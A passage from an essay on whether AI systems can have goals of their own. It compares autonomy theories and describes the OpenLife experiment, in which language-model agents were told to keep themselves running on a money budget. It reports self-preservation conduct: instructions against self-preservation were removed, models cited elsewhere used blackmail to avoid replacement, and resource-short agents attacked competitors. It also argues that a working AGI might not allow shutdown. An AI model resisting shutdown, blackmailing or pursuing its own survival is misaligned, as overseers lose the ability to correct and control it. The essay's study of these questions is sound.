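- goal-directedness, in which it tends to keep itself in a condition where it can survive
- agency, in which it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures
- open-endedness, in which it changes what it can sense, what it can do and what counts as doing well.

A language model that plans a long proof handles possible futures very well, but it doesn't rebuild anything it runs on. It therefore has something like anticipation, the third property, without self-maintenance, the first. In living things, anticipation grew out of staying alive. If AGI could plan without maintaining itself, that combination would be new.

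López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the inner source of purpose as one sign among several and say that it can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. They don't rule out machines having purposes of their own. They also criticise accounts that attribute agency to life without explaining how it arises, because such accounts give experimenters nothing to test.

Bruiger goes further and says that an AI tool's intelligence, like its goals, belongs to the programmer. This is hard to believe after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since no programmer at OpenAI or Anthropic knew how to refute it. A machine working towards someone else's goal can apparently have abilities that nobody else has.

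He also suspects that a general intelligence with no goals of its own may be a contradiction. He compares a general intelligence to a slave, who may carry out any order but still wants to live. The comparison assumes what he needs to show, because slaves were living people before anyone enslaved them. Current models work on a very wide variety of other people's projects without maintaining themselves. Some researchers deny that these models are general, so this isn't conclusive, but the range of tasks they can do has grown a great deal since 2021 with no sign that they first needed a life of their own.

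#### Whether a language model is an agent

In 2009 the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed three conditions for agency. A system has to set itself apart from its surroundings by its own activity (individuality), be the main source of its interactions with those surroundings (asymmetry), and regulate those interactions by its own norms (normativity). A bacterium looking for sugar meets all three conditions.

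Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied these conditions to ChatGPT in 2024 and concluded that it isn't an autonomous agent, describing it instead as a library that talks. They argue that it lacks individuality because its conversations don't produce or maintain it, and that its norms come from its developers and users. It meets the asymmetry condition only in part, because it normally responds only when someone writes to it.

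That description fits a chatbot better than the agents of 2026. A model that directs dozens of subagents starts many interactions after a single message from a person, so the asymmetry condition now counts against it less. The other two conditions still apply as before, because the agent's work doesn't keep it in existence, however long it works, and it didn't set the standard for success.

### The functionalist reply

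Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief, a pain or a goal because of the part it plays in a system, not because of what the system is made of or how it came about. On this view, a goal is whatever explains why a system keeps reaching the same outcome by different routes. A squirrel that finds one way to the bird feeder blocked will try another. A coding agent that can't install one piece of software may look for a substitute and, if that fails, write its own. In both cases, someone who knows the goal can predict how the system will respond to an obstacle without knowing anything about neurons or weights.

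Pezzulo and Levin take a similar view of goals, but they want engineers to learn much more from living things. They start from a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". A goal can be a preferred state that the system moves towards, even if the system doesn't know it has that goal.

A functionalist account of goals seems to give a thermostat a goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly object that stability is too weak a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. But a functionalist can answer that goals differ enormously in scale and in how flexibly a system pursues them. Pezzulo and Levin call the reach of a system's goals in space and time its "cognitive light cone". A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it, while a person may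 try to stabilise world food prices in the next century. A thermostat has one goal and one way of achieving it, so it matters very little whether we call it a "goal".

The functionalist can also point out that animals didn't choose their basic goals. Natural selection made squirrels hungry and afraid of hawks. If a goal that came from outside can't be one's own, then squirrels have no goals of their own either.

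For Bruiger, whether a goal is a system's own depends on whether the outcome affects the system now, not on who or what installed the goal. A squirrel that finds no nuts may starve, but a coding agent that fails to fix a program is no worse off. Evolution gave animals their goals, so the comparison with evolution does refute the claim that machine goals are borrowed simply because people put them there. It doesn't refute Bruiger's claim that a system must have a stake in the outcome.

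The claim about stakes has a difficulty too, because many animals pursue goals that kill them. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards, and a honeybee usually dies after stinging a person. People go on hunger strike for political causes, and it would be strange to say that a hunger striker's goal isn't their own because it is bad for their survival. Bruiger allows for some of this by saying that organisms act for their own well-being or that of their kind. But if an individual can have a goal that doesn't serve its own survival, it is less clear why a machine has to be able to die before it can have goals.

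Perhaps a being must be alive before it can acquire goals unrelated to staying alive. This has been true in every case so far, but all of those cases are organisms.

A more useful question for comparing machines with animals may be how firmly a system holds its goals. An animal's hunger stays with it in every situation and no instruction can remove it, whereas a user can replace a language model's goal with a single sentence. By the functionalist's standard, a goal that explains behaviour only until the next instruction is rather shallow. Training can produce more stable tendencies, such as being helpful, which are better candidates for goals of the model's own.

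### OpenLife

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to give language models something like a stake in their own survival. They set up six agents, based on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose only job was to keep themselves going. The agents could use the internet, write programs, post on social media and receive payments. They ran for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

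The researchers connected each model to other processes that stored memories, reported on its surroundings and suggested what it could do next. Each agent also wrote files describing its identity and how it should act, which it read every time it started. The most important addition was a budget. Every call to the model cost money, so an agent needed money to keep running, much as a bacterium needs sugar. An agent that ran out would stop, which the researchers treated as death.

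Some of the results resemble an organism adjusting to scarcity. One agent at first woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it took the name sami and rewrote its file to begin with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". Later it compiled its essays into a book, and a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned from work they hadn't been assigned.

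The agents also became more active without prompting. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and the share of such messages rose steeply from late April. The agents' self-directed writing also became easier to tell apart, even though two pairs of agents ran on the same models. (In conversation with one another, they continued to sound alike.)

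However, the rise in spontaneous messages followed a change in the agents' instructions. The original instructions, which came with the software OpenLife uses, described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and told it not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers replaced this with a description of the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself. Language models are trained on many stories about artificial beings that want to survive, so they can imitate such a character. If a few sentences can give an agent a drive to survive, a few more could probably remove it, which isn't true of a bacterium's drive to survive.

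The agents also failed at the one thing they had to do, since none of them earned enough to replace its starting balance of $600. On 9 May the researchers therefore began paying a basic income of $15 a day. At that rate, the $5 from sami's book would last eight hours. People also created the agents' accounts and repaired their failures. Some of the difficulty came from websites that require phone numbers and block automated users. But Masumori and colleagues also found that a model that is competent at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself going. METR's judgement tasks point to a similar weakness.

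OpenLife wouldn't have shown biological autonomy even if its agents had earned enough to cover their costs, and Masumori and colleagues don't claim that it is autopoietic. The agents rewrote some of their own files but did not make the models or computers they ran on. Their deaths would also have been less final than an animal's, because an agent's memories would still exist after its budget ran out, and anyone with the files and some money could restart it.

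The experiment shows that researchers can study self-maintenance in machines as a matter of degree. An agent that earned half its costs would be more self-sufficient than one that earned nothing, and one that also arranged its own repairs would be more self-sufficient still. A useful next test would give all agents the same instructions and compare those that face a real risk of running out of money with those that don't. If only the agents at risk learned to save and look for income, the budget would be serving some of the functions that hunger serves in animals.

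### An AGI with or without something at stake

If the first AGI resembles today's models and does nothing to keep itself in existence, it would be the first general intelligence with nothing at stake for itself. Its way of existing would be new compared with that of all animals, including humans, because all of them can die.

On Bruiger's account, an AGI would differ in kind from animals because it would have no life to lose. More operational autonomy would not change this, since a model with a time horizon of 27 years would have no more at stake than one with a horizon of 27 hours. On a functionalist account, the same AGI could have real goals, and having no life to lose would be another unusual feature, like being able to run in several places at once.

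Having nothing at stake could also affect what such an AGI does. It could start sixty copies of itself on a dangerous or hopeless line of work and delete them afterwards, while an animal has only one life to risk. But it wouldn't necessarily let people switch it off. A system with a job to do has a reason to keep running until it finishes, even if its existence means nothing to it. Masumori and colleagues cite an experiment in which models used blackmail to avoid being replaced, and another in which agents short of resources attacked competitors instead of doing their assigned tasks, but neither result shows that the models had anything to lose.

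An AGI with biological autonomy would be closer to an animal, but how close would depend on how it kept itself going. If it only earned the money for its computers, it would depend on the world roughly as a company does. If it also built and repaired its own hardware, it would be more like an organism. It would still risk very little if it could always be restored from a saved copy. To be as vulnerable as an animal, it would have to do without copies, and would then lose one of the main things that make digital minds unlike animal ones. Its origin might also be more like an animal's, since Bruiger suspects that only some form of selection could produce real autonomy.

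He advises developers not to try, because a machine with its own interests might act against ours. Most developers also have little commercial reason to try, since customers want help with their own goals. The instruction that Masumori and colleagues had to delete shows that at least one maker of agents expected a machine to have no goals of its own.
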